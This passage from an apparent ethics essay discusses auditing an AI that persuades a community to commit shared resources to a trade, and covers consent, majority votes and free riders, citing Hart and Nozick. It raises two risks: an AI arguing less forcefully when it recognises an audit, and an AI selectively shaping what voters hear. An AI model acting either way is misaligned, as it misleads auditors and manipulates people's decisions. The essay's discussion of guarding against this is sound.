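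Other problems could also distort the results. People might discuss what they heard with neighbours in other groups, which would make the groups look more alike. An AI that recognised the audit could argue less forcefully than usual, so the auditors should compare its arguments with those it makes outside the audit. An effect might fade within months, or build up only over a year of conversations, so results from a single afternoon may be a poor guide to the final decision.

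The audit also persuades people, and two of the groups hear only one side. Auditors should therefore ask permission first, tell people that their answers won't commit any resources, and afterwards give everyone the arguments they missed. People who agree to take part may be easier to persuade than those who don't. Auditors could reduce the harm by testing people from elsewhere, but the results might not apply to this community. They should also decide beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure, or the AI's supporters could call any result acceptable.

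### People who still refuse

Suppose the AI passes the audit, everyone who wants to hear both sides does, and after the waiting period 780 people accept and 220 still refuse. The 780 can give permission only for what is theirs to decide. If the resources can be divided equally, they can commit their own shares, which would put 3.9% of the total into the trade instead of 5%. If a similar proportion accepts in distant communities, the trade is smaller but just as worthwhile per unit of resources committed.

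Some resources, such as a community's only river or large hall, can't be divided, so a decision about them binds everyone. Most people accept that a majority may sometimes make such decisions, as when a government spends taxes on a telescope that many voters don't want. But then the authority comes from a fair vote, not from the refusers' consent or a forecast that they would agree if they were wiser. The vote is easier to justify if the refusers accepted the voting rules before the dispute, had an equal say, and can try to reverse the decision later. It is harder to justify if the trade uses something they need or something central to how they live.

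The majority might object that refusers who love forests will enjoy the benefits without paying. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from others' cooperation can owe a fair share of the effort. Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the example of neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. He argued that someone who has enjoyed listening but never agreed to take part doesn't have to give up a day when their turn comes. The case for making the 220 pay is weaker still, because nobody can show them that the forests exist.

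A vote also makes the audit more important. In the first audit, 35% accepted the trade after neutral information and 85% after hearing only the case for it. An AI that chose what voters heard could therefore turn a clear minority into a large majority, in effect overriding the refusers by persuading their neighbours. Faulty persuasion mainly wrongs the people it persuades when they commit only their own shares, but in a vote it also wrongs people the AI didn't persuade.

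After the decision, the 780 can still talk to the refusers about the trade as neighbours. But they shouldn't send the AI back to argue with people who have thought it over and refused, or make anyone's housing or heating depend on changing their mind. They also shouldn't report the result as unanimous. If the community votes again in ten years, newcomers and children who have grown up since should hear the refusers' reasons from the refusers themselves.
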